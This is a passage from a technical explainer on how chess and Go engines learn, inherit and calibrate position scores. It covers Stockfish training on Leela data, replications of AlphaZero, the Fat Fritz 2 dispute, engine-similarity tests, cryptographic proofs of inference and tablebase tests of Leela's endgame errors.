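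The score is also valid only under the rules of the training games. AlphaGo's value network learned from games that all gave White 7.5 points for moving second. Handicap games normally drop these points, but AlphaGo's developers kept them when it gave weaker programs extra stones at the start, because the network had learned to score positions only under that rule.

### Another program's scores

Since June 2021, Stockfish has used networks trained on data from the Leela project, as Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced. For version 18, the developers could train on more than 100 billion positions with Leela evaluations, according to Stockfish's release notes. For version 19, they used hundreds of billions, all rescored with "a strong Leela net".

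One reason to copy scores is that a single game gives little information about a position. If White's expected score is 70%, one game can still only end in 100%, 50% or 0%, so the network needs many games from similar positions to learn the average. A strong network's score already estimates that average.

Stockfish's training program can also combine the two targets. Sobczyk (2022), in *Basic training procedure (train.py)*, describes a setting called lambda. At 1.0 the network learns only from the teacher's score, at 0.0 only from the game's result, and in between from a mixture:

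target = λ × (expected result implied by the teacher's score) + (1 - λ) × (actual result).

Suppose the teacher rates a fortress at 80% for the attacker, but every game from it ends in a draw. With λ = 1, the student's loss is lowest when it also outputs 80%, so it would be penalized for giving the correct answer, 50%. With λ = 0.75, the target is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5%, so including the game results removes only a quarter of the error.

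The training program may also preserve some of the teacher's errors, because it sometimes skips positions whose score conflicts with the result of the game. This filter is on by default because it helped with some datasets, usually ones containing Leela's data. Skipping these positions makes sense when the result is a fluke, such as after a blunder in a won position. However, if the teacher has misjudged a fortress, the filter can discard the draws that could have corrected the mistake. Sobczyk reports that turning the filter off makes a small but measurable difference on some datasets, but doesn't break this down by type of position.

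The student's program can still be stronger than the teacher's. Stockfish is trained to copy Leela's scores, but its developers say it consistently wins engine championships. It searches far more positions than Leela, and search can correct an inherited error if it reaches the refutation.

### A transformer trained on Stockfish

DeepMind's 270-million-weight transformer, which plays without search, learned entirely from Stockfish 16's scores. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish score every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds for each move. The resulting 15.3 billion scores would have taken a single processor thread 8,864 days. They converted each score to a percentage and divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins. Given a position and a move, the network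 estimates the probability that Stockfish's score falls into each bin. It plays the move with the highest average predicted score.

The model is trained to predict the evaluation Stockfish would give after a 50-millisecond search, without using game results. Its prediction can therefore be accurate even when Stockfish's evaluation of the position is wrong.

The network didn't copy its teacher perfectly. In a tournament among the programs, it was rated 2299, while its teacher, the 50-millisecond Stockfish, was rated 2711. With a 412-point deficit, the network would be expected to score about 9% in a match against its teacher. The teacher was also weakened by having to spend equal time on good and bad moves. Stockfish was rated 2935 when given 1.5 seconds for the whole position, which is about the same total time. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025)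 describes a similar network trained on Stockfish 17.

Some of the network's faults came from how Ruoss and colleagues prepared the target. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves instead of a centipawn score. They recorded all such cases as 100%, so a checkmate in three had the same target as a checkmate in five. In one game, a smaller version of the network passed over a checkmate in three and started one in five. Since the network has no memory of its earlier moves, it can switch from one winning plan to another without completing any, much as Samuel's checkers program could with its two kings. For play on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when both programs rated all five above 99%, so the network's blitz rating of 2895 against people partly reflects Stockfish's choices.

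The network also can't recognize a draw by repetition, because its input contains only the current position, not the moves before it. The input is the same whether a winning position is occurring for the first time or the third. Ruoss and colleagues corrected this outside the network by assigning a score of 50% to any move that would complete a threefold repetition, but the network's scores still don't account for a forced repetition before that move.

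Ruoss and colleagues also compared training targets using a network of nine million weights. It solved 83.3% of a set of puzzles when trained to predict scores for moves, 77.5% when trained to predict scores for positions, and 65.7% when trained to predict only Stockfish's best move. Most of this difference came from the amount of data, since one position yields about 30 move scores but only one position score and one best move. When they gave all three versions the same number of examples, the advantage of move scores largely disappeared.

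### Which positions the network learns from

The loss is an average over the training positions, so an error in a position counts in proportion to how often that position appears. If the network is off by 1 in a position that makes up one millionth of the data, the error adds only one millionth to the average loss, and training does little to correct it. The network can still score a rare position accurately if it resembles common ones. It is more likely to misjudge positions whose whole type is rare, or which resemble common positions but have a different value.

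Games produce very uneven data because they all start from the same position and then branch. Neumann and Gros counted positions in the self-play games of AlphaZero-style programs for Connect Four and Pentago, and found that a position's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the thousandth most common position occurred about a thousandth as often as the most common one. The value loss rose steadily as positions became rarer, even though a solver needed less time for the rarer positions in Connect Four.

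The most common positions in the training data aren't always the most important. Games of checkers and of Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, often reach the same few endings, so these endings are unusually common in the data. Neumann and Gros found that larger networks became better at these endings but worse at early positions, which matter more, and that beyond a certain size the programs became weaker. Developers can change how often each position is used in training. Neumann and Gros report that the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues solved more puzzles when training sampled all distinct positions equally often than when it sampled them as often as they occurred in human games.

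For NNUE networks, developers also remove positions in which a capture or another tactic is about to change the balance. Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, describe a procedure for this that they developed for xiangqi (Chinese chess). They collected 44,000 grandmaster games and 30,000 games between programs, and tried every legal move in every position to obtain more positions. They kept a position only if it passed three tests:

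- Neither king is in check.
- Playing out the pending captures changes the score by no more than 60 centipawns.
- A regular search changes the score by no more than 70 centipawns.

The last test excludes positions such as one where a knight can attack the king and a rook at once, then win the rook a move later. A search limited to captures might miss this tactic.

Tan and Watkinson Medina also recommend balancing the scores of the training positions. Half the positions should favour the player to move, at least half should score between -100 and +100, and at least 40% should score outside that range. They warn that a program trained only on equal positions would give away two rooks and still score the game as equal. They report that training on unfiltered positions produced much larger errors and sometimes didn't converge, and that the resulting program might sacrifice pieces for no reason.

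Their network won 65% of its games against the handwritten function it replaced, a gain of about 100 Elo. This shows that the procedure can produce a useful network, but not how much the filter contributed, because they didn't compare the network with one trained on unfiltered positions. The source of the gain is also unclear. The handwritten function only added up a value for each piece on its square, and a network that copied it exactly would play no better. The network may therefore have learned from scores that included some search, but the paper doesn't specify this. Tan and Watkinson Medina tested only xiangqi and leave Western chess to future work.

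Stockfish's training program has a simpler filter, which skips positions whose best move is a capture. Sobczyk wrote in 2022 that training on such positions produced worse networks "for some reason" and that nobody had proposed a better remedy. The filter does little harm to Stockfish's play, because the search plays out most captures before it uses the network, but it leaves the network with little training on positions in the middle of an exchange.

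### Calibration: do positions scored at 70% yield 70%?

A score is calibrated if the results match it on average. For example, among positions that a program scores at 70%, the player should go on to collect 70% of the points. Training on results pushes a network towards calibration, but alpha-beta search works without it because the search depends on the order of the scores.

Stockfish's developers therefore calibrate the displayed score afterward, by fitting a curve to the scores and results of the program's games against itself:

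P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 - x) / s)).

Here x is the displayed score in pawns and s determines how steeply the curve rises. Replacing x with -x in the formula gives the chance of a loss. At x = 1 the exponent is zero for any s, which gives the 50% chance of winning that defines the scale. The September 2026 refit, recorded by Next Chess Move, used about two million games and gave s = 0.2 for positions with 58 of the initial 78 points of material left on the board. The refit changed the displayed numbers but not the moves.

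The table applies this curve to five scores. Its last column uses the Lichess formula, which Ruoss and colleagues used to convert Stockfish's scores for their transformer.

| Stockfish score | Win | Draw | Expected score | Lichess formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 50% | 50% |
| +50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 54% | 55% |
| +100 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 59% |
| +150 | 92.5% | 7.5% | 96% | 63% |
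| +230 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 70% |

An output of 70% from the transformer thus corresponds to a Stockfish score of about +230, from which Stockfish almost always wins against itself. Stockfish 16, the transformer's teacher, had an older curve, but +100 on its scale also corresponded to a 50% chance of winning. The transformer may predict its target accurately and still be poorly calibrated for games between strong programs.

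An outsider can check calibration without access to the network's weights. They collect games that the developers didn't use for fitting, record the program's score in each position at a fixed amount of search, and group the positions by score. They then compare each group's average score with its average result, counting a draw as half a point if the program reports expected scores and as zero if it reports chances of winning. Stockfish's *WDL model* provides scripts that fit curves relating scores to results for any collection of games with recorded scores.

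A claim about what a score means has to be tested on games between the players it describes. Stockfish's curve describes Stockfish playing itself with 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, so games between amateurs can't refute it. The developers start their games from openings that favour one side, because balanced openings would nearly always lead to draws. The curve may therefore fit less well for games that start differently.

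Suppose a tester takes 1,000 positions evaluated at 70%, each from a different game, and the player to move scores only 64%. Chance would typically shift the result by about 1.4 percentage points, so the six-point shortfall is strong evidence of miscalibration. If the 1,000 positions came from only 20 games, they would share 20 results, and chance could easily shift the average by 10 points. AlphaGo's developers had this problem with complete games. For the same reason, the 109 million positions behind Stockfish's latest curve contain about two million independent results.

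A program can pass this test while misjudging a class of positions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 positions are fortresses that always end in a draw, and the other 900 yield 72.2% on average. The whole group then yields 70%, as predicted, although the program overrates every fortress by 20 percentage points. To find such an error, the tester has to check the fortresses separately.

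## What developers publish and what replications have found

Anyone can download the Stockfish and Leela networks and test their calibration. People outside DeepMind cannot do this for AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, because the company published papers on these programs but did not release their weights. Researchers who wanted such a network had to train their own.

### What each project released

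Settings (hyperparameters) are numbers developers choose before training, such as how many positions the program searches for each move. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks. A question mark means publication is unconfirmed.

| Program | Architecture | Settings | Compute | Training code | Training data | Weights | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | yes | yes | ? | no | no | no | public matches |
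| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | yes | most | 64 GPUs for training, self-play hardware not stated | no | no | no | ? |
| AlphaZero (2017) | yes | most | 5,064 TPUs, 9 hours for chess | no | no | no | 10 of 100 against Stockfish |
| ELF OpenGo (2019) | yes | yes | 2,008 GPUs, 16 days | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Leela Chess Zero (since 2018) | yes | ? | volunteers' computers, total ? | yes | yes | yes | in the training data |
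| KataGo (2019 run) | yes | yes | up to 28 GPUs, 19 days | yes | yes | yes | ? |
| Stockfish (2026) | yes | yes | ? | yes | yes | yes | test results |

A description of the architecture lets outsiders build a network of the same design and work out how much arithmetic it needs, but it doesn't let them calculate the original program's score for any position. Published games let them check the program's moves with another program, but are less useful for checking its scores unless the record includes the score at each move. The developers may also have chosen which games to show. Silver and colleagues published ten games from AlphaZero's 100-game match with Stockfish, all AlphaZero wins, although 72 of the 100 games were draws.

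An outsider who has the weights and a program that runs them can score any position, compare the scores of related positions, look for opponents that exploit the network's mistakes, and examine its activations. Training data shows which kinds of position were rare and whether the game results agreed with the scores. Training code lets researchers change one setting and retrain the network, if they can afford it.

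Researchers therefore find most weaknesses in open programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a 2022 paper on opponents that exploit a network's errors, targeted KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. The lack of a similar list of failures for AlphaZero is weak evidence that it has none.

Openly released data can also become unavailable. In the KataGo paper, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) had to estimate part of the computation used to train Leela Zero, a volunteer replication of AlphaGo Zero, because hosting problems had made some of the project's data inaccessible.

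### ELF OpenGo

In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) describe Facebook's attempt to repeat AlphaZero's training for Go. They used 2,000 GPUs to play games and eight more to train a network the same size as AlphaZero's. The program played about 20 million games in 16 days, and its developers judged it stronger than the best human players after nine days.

Tian and colleagues first had to fill gaps in DeepMind's papers. Neither the AlphaGo Zero paper nor the AlphaZero paper gave the value of c, the constant in the search's bonus for rarely visited moves, so they compared three values in shortened training runs and chose 1.5. They also had to choose the size of the virtual loss, which the program temporarily counts against a line while one processor thread is exploring it, so that other threads explore different lines. A virtual loss of 1 worked well. A version that used 0.1 won only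 22% of its games against the version that used 1, a deficit of about 220 Elo, so a poor choice could have made a good network look weak.

Researchers replicating AlphaZero couldn't tell how large its replay buffer was, the store of recent games used for training, so they used AlphaGo Zero's size of 500,000 games. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had trained the policy head on each move's share of search visits throughout the game or switched to only the most visited move after move 30. They used the visit shares throughout.

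The program's best-known result is a 20-0 record against four of the world's top 30 professionals. It had 50 seconds per move, and the humans had unlimited time. The network in those games was an early prototype that Tian and colleagues say can't be reproduced, because they changed the code while training it. The network from the documented training run never played the professionals. Its developers infer that it is also superhuman because the version they selected beats the prototype by about 150 Elo. That inference is reasonable, since the prototype won all its games against the professionals, but the evidence is indirect.

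The replication also produced findings that DeepMind's papers lacked, several of them about the value head. Early in training, the network overrated White's chances, so Black resigned too early and the stored games became less varied. The falling value loss was misleading, because the network was predicting results that its own mistake had helped to produce. The developers fixed this by training on equal numbers of Black and White wins.

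A mistake in the code reduced the weight of the policy term in the loss to 1/362 of its intended value, so the value head learned much faster than the policy head. The program reached roughly the level of a strong amateur and then hardly improved. Tian and colleagues conclude that search with only a value network can reach only a fairly low playing strength in Go. This is evidence that the policy head matters more in Go than one would expect from Neumann and Gros's argument.

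The network also never fully mastered ladders, which human beginners learn early. In a ladder, one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture them on every move. A single distant stone can decide who wins the chase. Tian and colleagues collected 100 ladder positions from online games and tested the network on them throughout training. Its error rate rose and fell, and some errors remained at the end. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move removed only some of them. The developers suspect that convolutional networks memorize particular ladders because each layer passes information only between neighbouring points.

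One replication found that a network's strength can fall during training without the usual measurement showing it. Ratings rose almost steadily when each network was compared only with the one just before it, but a tournament among all the saved networks showed a decline between training steps 300,000 and 400,000. Strength varied a lot from one saved network to the next, even late in training, so a replication's result depends partly on which network its developers select.

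Tian and colleagues also tested DeepMind's change of method between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero used a new network for self-play only if it won at least 55% of its games against the current one, while AlphaZero used each new network immediately. Tian and colleagues trained a small network with each method for 12 hours, and the one trained with AlphaZero's method won their match 100-0. They attribute this to speed, because without pauses for evaluation games, the program could play more than five times as many training games on their hardware.

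### KataGo

Wu wanted to reach ELF's strength with much less computing. KataGo trained for 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF. It then played three 400-game matches against ELF's final network, winning 239 games when both programs were limited to 1,600 positions per move, and 246 and 254 when they had about equal time. KataGo was therefore stronger under both conditions, by 69 to 96 Elo.

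One of Wu's changes addresses the shortage of game results. Each game gives the policy head a new target at every move but gives the value head only one result. Shorter searches would produce more games and so more results, but the policy head needs long searches to learn better moves. KataGo therefore chose at random between a full search and a shorter one on each turn, and trained only on the turns with a full search. At first, it searched 600 positions on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest. This averaged 225 positions per turn, so KataGo could play almost three times as many games with the same amount of searching as it could by searching 600 positions on every turn.

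Another change is the ownership map, which gives the network a training target for every intersection. If the network loses a game because it misevaluated one corner, the result alone shows only that its evaluation was too high. The ownership targets also show which part of the board it got wrong, so it should need fewer games to correct the error.

Wu measured the effect of each change by leaving it out in training runs of about two days. The last column shows how much longer the version without that change had to train to reach the same strength.

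| Change left out | Training time |
|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and final score | 1.65 times |
| Layers that share information across the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs, such as ladders, and a few endgame shortcuts | 1.55 times |
| Mixing long and short searches | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try more moves, then removing the extra visits from the training target | 1.25 times |

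The product of these factors is about 9, but KataGo was about 50 times as efficient as ELF. Wu suspects that the short runs understate the benefits and that differences in software and hardware explain some of the rest. He didn't have the thousands of processors needed to rerun ELF or AlphaZero for an exact comparison. The smaller factors are also uncertain because the strength of ELF's networks varied so much during training.

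KataGo reached superhuman strength with c = 1.1 instead of ELF's 1.5, and it restored a test that new networks had to pass before playing training games. A strong program therefore needed neither DeepMind's unpublished constants nor its later training schedule, though a bad choice could still do harm. The run in Wu's paper used 513 GPU-days. KataGo's developers have kept training since then, and by 2022 its latest networks had used over 15,000 GPU-days, so a measurement on "KataGo" means little unless the tester names the network.

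### Leela Chess Zero

Leela's developers repeated AlphaZero's method for chess on volunteers' computers instead of in a data centre. AlphaZero had used 5,000 TPUs to play its 44 million training games in nine hours. Leela's developers started with small networks, which play games faster and improve sooner but stop improving sooner. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, they moved in steps from 6 blocks with 64 filters (the numbers a layer keeps for each square) to 20 blocks with 256, the size of AlphaZero's network.

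After about two months, in April 2018, the German chess software company ChessBase put Leela's strength at 2700 on good hardware, about the level of a leading grandmaster. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues called it the strongest chess program with a deep neural network. By then Leela had gone well beyond replication by adding a separate draw probability and transformers. Researchers could study its T82 network because the project had released the weights.

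Nobody outside DeepMind can set up a match between Leela and AlphaZero, so it is impossible to test whether Leela has ever exactly equalled AlphaZero. Both have played Stockfish, but not the same version on the same hardware. Still, Leela's success shows that DeepMind's published method works for chess without DeepMind's code or data.

### Equal strength does not mean equal scores

Two equally strong programs can evaluate many positions differently. Suppose one network overrates locked positions by ten percentage points and the other overrates open ones by the same amount. If both kinds of position are equally common, the programs may tie a long match even though their evaluations differ in nearly every game. The match result shows that both programs lost about the same number of points through their errors, but not whether they made the same errors.

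During training, ELF's network soon chose the same move as human professionals in about 46% of positions. That share stopped rising after 125,000 training steps, but the network's strength kept growing for about another million steps. A replication can therefore succeed when judged by its agreement with a reference player and fail when judged by its playing strength, or the reverse.

Each network learned to predict its own program's games, so some differences in their scores are not errors. KataGo also trained on several board sizes and sets of rules, while ELF trained on only one of each.

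To check whether a replication reproduces the original's scores, a tester has to give both networks the same positions, limit the search to one node and compare the outputs. Networks from ELF and Leela Zero suit this test because they run in the same program, which rules out differences in the search. The comparison is impossible with AlphaZero. Tian and colleagues compared their network with DeepMind's only by overall playing strength, which is evidence about the training method but not about any particular AlphaZero score. Separate training runs of the same program can also differ.

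Reproducing a score exactly is easy when the weights are public. Stockfish's network uses whole numbers, so the same weights and the same position should give the same output on any computer. Leela's networks use fractions, which different processors may round slightly differently.

### The dispute over AlphaZero's first match with Stockfish

AlphaZero's 2017 match against Stockfish 8 made its evaluation famous, but many people doubted that the match was fair. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, a score of 64% and a lead of about 100 Elo. Silver and colleagues gave each side one minute per move. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with a one-gigabyte hash table for storing positions it had already searched. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs.

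Critics objected that a fixed minute per move prevented Stockfish from saving time for difficult decisions, that its version was a year old, that it had no opening book, and that its hash table was far too small. At 70 million positions per second, Stockfish examined about 4.2 billion positions in a minute, but its one-gigabyte hash table could hold only about 100 million, even if each took only ten bytes. It must have overwritten many of its earlier results, though many of the 4.2 billion positions were repeats or too shallow to be worth storing.

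In their 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues had already partly answered the objection about openings. AlphaZero played Stockfish 100 times from each of the 12 most popular human openings and outscored it from every one, so Stockfish didn't lose only because it had to find its own opening moves.

DeepMind changed the match conditions for the version of the paper published in *Science* in December 2018. In a new match of 1,000 games, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes for its hash table. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, for a score of 57%. This corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo, half the earlier figure. The original conditions may have exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, although games with more time also produce more draws, which shrink rating differences. In additional matches, AlphaZero also beat a newer Stockfish and a version with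 an opening book.

Neither match isolates the effect of the evaluation function, since the programs also differed in search and hardware. Stockfish's developers soon made up the difference in strength. According to the release notes for Stockfish 11, which still had a handwritten evaluation, it was 150 Elo stronger than the version that "famously lost a match".

### Stockfish's public training process

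Stockfish's developers work almost entirely in public. When someone proposes a change, volunteers' computers play the new version against the current one on the Fishtest platform. The log entry for an accepted change gives the reason for it and the test results, including unflattering ones that a company might well leave out of an announcement, such as the August 2026 network's small deficit in fast games.

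Stockfish's networks are trained in several long stages. The developers used to start each one by hand, which made the process harder to follow. In January 2026, they announced that with version 18 they had moved to standard recipes that run the stages automatically and that others can repeat. The training program, nnue-pytorch, is also public. Repeating a recipe should produce a network of similar strength, but not necessarily the same weights, because training normally involves random choices. Few outsiders could afford the computing needed to repeat the training in full, with more than 100 billion positions.

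Users who compile Stockfish can check that their copy works like the official one. The command "bench" searches from a fixed set of positions and prints the total number of positions it examined. The developers publish the correct number, which was 5423738 for version 2.3.1. Even a small error in the evaluation is likely to change which lines the search skips, and therefore the total. The check can detect accidental errors but not deliberate tampering, because a program could be written to print the correct number regardless of what it searched.

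These records are mainly about playing strength. A network passes if the program wins more games with it, whether or not its scores have become more accurate. Anyone who wants to know how a new network scores fortresses, for example, has to test that separately, but can do so on the day of its release.

### Fat Fritz 2

Open code and weights also make it easy to sell someone else's program under a new name. ChessBase released Fat Fritz 2 in February 2021 for €99.90 and advertised it as the new number one. In *Statement on Fat Fritz 2*, VandeVondele replied for the Stockfish team that the program was Stockfish with a new name, a few changed parameters and a different network.

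Albert Silver (not David Silver of DeepMind) created the network, and this was his third such project. *Fat Fritz 2 is a rip-off*, a joint statement by Lichess and the Stockfish and Leela teams, reports that he entered a renamed Leela with his own network in the 2018 Top Chess Engine Championship. ChessBase sold a later version as Fat Fritz. According to the statement, the Fat Fritz 2 network differed from Stockfish's only in layer size, and independent tests found the program weaker than the Stockfish version it came from.

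Stockfish's licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), lets anyone sell a modified version if they give buyers the licence text and the source code, including their changes. ChessBase at first supplied neither. It later provided the code but kept the network's weights proprietary. VandeVondele argued that the licence covers everything needed to build the program. Anyone checking the evaluation mainly needed the weights, since nearly all the rest was already public.

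In an interview for Lichess' *Stockfish vs ChessBase, Round 1*, ChessBase's chief executive, Matthias Wüllenweber, admitted the violation but called it a mistake that the company had tried to correct within days. He also admitted "overzealous boasting", but pointed out that the packaging named Stockfish and said he considered the new network original and valuable.

The dispute grew when someone anonymously published what appeared to be the source code of Houdini 6, another program that ChessBase sold. A Lichess developer found more than 1,000 lines that clearly matched Stockfish's and copied comments, including one that began "To compile stockfish". Wüllenweber replied that Houdini's author had expressed the same ideas in his own way. The Stockfish team also gave the court evidence that the published code, once compiled, behaved like the program on sale.

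The Stockfish developers withdrew ChessBase's licence. When the company kept distributing their software, they sued and announced the suit in *Our lawsuit against ChessBase*. The judge made no ruling at a hearing in Munich in July 2022. According to Lichess, which had sided with Stockfish from the start, she seemed convinced that Houdini came from Stockfish and told ChessBase to prove otherwise.

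The two sides settled later that year. ChessBase agreed to stop selling products that contained Stockfish code, and the developers agreed to restore ChessBase's licence after one year. According to Stockfish, ChessBase also had to appoint an officer for free-software compliance, publish a list of its products that contain such software, and release any networks it offers for use with Stockfish under the GPL or a compatible licence. The Stockfish team asked for no damages. The case ended without a court deciding whether a network's weights count as source code.

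### Engine similarity tests

A program's moves may show its origin even when its source code is secret. Don Dailey, one of the programmers of the chess engine Komodo, developed a test called Sim03 between 2010 and 2012. It gives two engines the same 8,238 positions and counts how often they choose the same move. According to the site rebel13.nl, the test exposed several programs as derivatives of Rybka 3 and Fruit 2.1, two strong engines of the time.

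The test works best with very little search, because strong engines that search deeply tend to find the same good moves even when their evaluations are very different. In *Similarity Report 2019 Addendum*, Whittington and Schröder therefore limited 137 engines to a search one move deep. They also repeated the test on 160,000 positions, divided by stage of the game, in case the original set was unrepresentative.

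In one comparison of chess engines, Fire 7.1 chose the same move as Stockfish 7 in between 70% and almost 90% of positions, depending on the stage of the game. Successive early versions of Komodo became less like Stockfish, but the similarity then jumped by about 15 percentage points with Komodo 9 and 10. With 8,238 positions, chance typically shifts a percentage by only half a point, so chance is very unlikely to explain the jump. The cause is still unclear, because developers may copy code, or they may read an open program, adopt its ideas and write their own version.

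Neural networks make the cause even harder to identify. Programmers who wrote evaluation functions by hand made thousands of small choices independently, so close agreement between two programs was suspicious. But networks trained on the same data can agree closely without any copying. Suppose two teams separately train networks on Leela's public scores, and each network picks the move that Leela's scores favour in 80% of positions. If their departures from Leela are independent, both will pick Leela's move in 64% of positions. Positions with one obvious move would raise that figure. Shared mistakes aren't proof of copying either, because both networks can learn to misjudge the same fortress from Leela's scores.

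The test can detect a shared network, but it can also wrongly suggest that two engines share code, or miss code they do share. Orion 0.7 NNUE closely matched Stockfish 12. In the forum thread *NNUE Research Project*, Orion's developer explained that he had loaded Stockfish's network to test his own code for running such networks. Fat Fritz 2 used Stockfish's search with a different network, and the test is poorly suited to detecting a copied search because it nearly eliminates search.

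A contributor to another thread, *NNUE variation*, proposed an experiment to distinguish copying from convergence. The engine Minic had resembled Stockfish 12 when Minic used a network from outside its own project. Minic's developer could train a new network on Minic's own data and repeat the similarity test. If the similarity stayed high, networks trained on different data must independently converge on similar evaluations. If it fell, the earlier similarity came mostly from the borrowed network or its data.

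Comparing weights would be more conclusive, because two networks that start from different random weights almost never end up with the same ones, even if they learn from the same data and choose the same moves. But this requires access to both networks, and a company that has copied one has good reason to refuse.

### Proving that a network produced a score

A developer can use cryptography to let outsiders check a network's scores without releasing the network. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each score, the developer then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed weights produced that score from the given position and reveals nothing else about them. DeepMind could in principle do this for AlphaZero.

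To make the proof, a program rewrites the network's calculation as a long list of equations in whole numbers. Simple steps such as multiplication and addition translate directly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that for other steps, the program can list all the valid pairs of inputs and outputs in a table and prove that every pair in the calculation appears there. Whoever checks the proof doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation.

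"Leela vs the World" was an attempt to apply this to chess. RyanCao7's *leela_vs_world* provides code for a game on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, in which people vote on moves against a chess network and bet on the result. The code includes a prover for the network. Running a network on a blockchain is too expensive, so someone has to run it elsewhere, and bettors need proof that this person didn't substitute another network. Secrecy wasn't the reason for using proofs, since Leela's weights are public. The project's description reports no proof times or test results.

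Ryan Cao was also a founder of Modulus Labs, a startup that worked on such proofs. In *The Cost of Intelligence*, Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023) compared six proof systems on simple neural networks and concluded that practical use would need a new one designed for the purpose. Proving is still slow for large networks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a language model with seven billion weights, though checking the proof took 2.4 seconds.

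The same paper proposes a method that needs much less computation. The developer commits to all the network's activations and then reveals those along one path through the layers, so that the checker can recompute them. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking about 12. But the checker sees only a sample, so a cheater who altered a few activations might go undetected. The checker also sees some of the weights, which is a problem if the developer wants to keep them secret.

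T82 has about a sixtieth as many weights as that language model, and Stockfish's NNUE already calculates in whole numbers, so proofs for single chess scores should take considerably less computation. But the score on a user's screen usually comes from a search. For Leela, a proof of that score would have to cover thousands of network outputs and every choice the search made between them.

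## Checking scores against solved positions

To check whether a score is correct, a tester needs positions with a known game-theoretic value. A proof that a certain network produced the score isn't enough. Such values are known for huge numbers of chess endings, but in Go only for endings with a special structure. Computers have also solved some small games completely.

### How a tablebase works

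A tablebase stores the value of every position with a given set of pieces. The program that builds it works backward from finished games, a method known as retrograde analysis. For king and rook against king, it lists every legal arrangement of the three pieces with each side to move. It marks checkmates as lost for the side to move and stalemates as draws. Then it applies two rules over and over:

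- If at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, the position is won.
- If every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, the position is lost.

Suppose White has a king on g6 and a rook on f1, and Black's king is on h8. White can checkmate by moving the rook to f8, so the first rule marks this position as won. If Black's king is on g8 instead and Black is to move, the only legal move is to h8, so the second rule marks that position as lost. Each round reaches one move further back from checkmate. When a round marks nothing new, the remaining positions are draws. Captures and promotions lead to other sets of pieces, so the program has to solve those sets first.

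This procedure is exact, so independently written programs should produce identical tables. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, built a new table for king and rook against king. It has 175,168 legal positions with White to move, and the longest win takes 16 moves. Both numbers match other people's earlier calculations.

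The answers are exact only for the rules the table assumes. Tables usually leave out castling. Those that record the distance to checkmate also ignore the 50-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a 2024 talk by Haque, Husna and colleagues, reports that the tables are complete for up to seven pieces, including the kings, and that eight-piece tables are under construction.

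### Wrong moves and wrong scores

A move error changes the true result, for instance from a win to a draw. A score error is a difference between the score and the true result. A program can make either error without the other.

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Rejwana Haque, Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller describe a queen ending in which the player to move can force checkmate in three moves. On the scale from -1 to +1, Leela's value head gives 0.35 after the winning queen move and 0.01 after another queen move that only draws. The first score should be 1. Leela still finds the winning move after a very short search, because that move has the higher score. The 0.35 also poorly predicts Leela's own results, since a program that searches would hardly ever miss such a short win.

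A tablebase lets a tester measure both kinds of error. For move errors, the tester counts the positions in which the program's move changes the result. For score errors, the tester can average the squared difference between v and the true value of +1, 0 or -1 across positions. In this example, the squared difference is (1 - 0.35)² ≈ 0.42. The large chess studies count move errors, so they provide only indirect evidence about the value head.

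### Leela in endings with three to five pieces

In 2021, Haque, Wei and Müller tested Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) 0.27 on three endings with three pieces and six with four. They used every position in which a mistake was possible, about 20.7 million in all. Lc0's strong network made a move error in 0.23% of the four-piece positions when it played the policy head's first choice, and in 0.003% with a search of 400 visits.

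They also tested a network from an early stage of the same training run. It erred in 10% of the four-piece positions without search and in 0.8% with 400 visits, which is still worse than the strong network without search. Several moves often preserve the result, so even this barely trained network got 90% of the positions right without search, which provides a baseline for comparison.

In the thesis version of *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque added a harder ending, queen and rook against queen, and used a random 1% of its positions. The table gives the strong network's error rates.

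| Search | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy head only) | 0.009% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 visits | 0 | 0.003% | 0.086% |
| 1,600 visits | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

Errors became much more common with each added piece, but part of the last increase comes from the choice of ending. Haque picked the last ending because it contains very long wins. It also has difficult draws. Without search, Leela erred in 5.2% of the drawn positions and 1.1% of the won ones.

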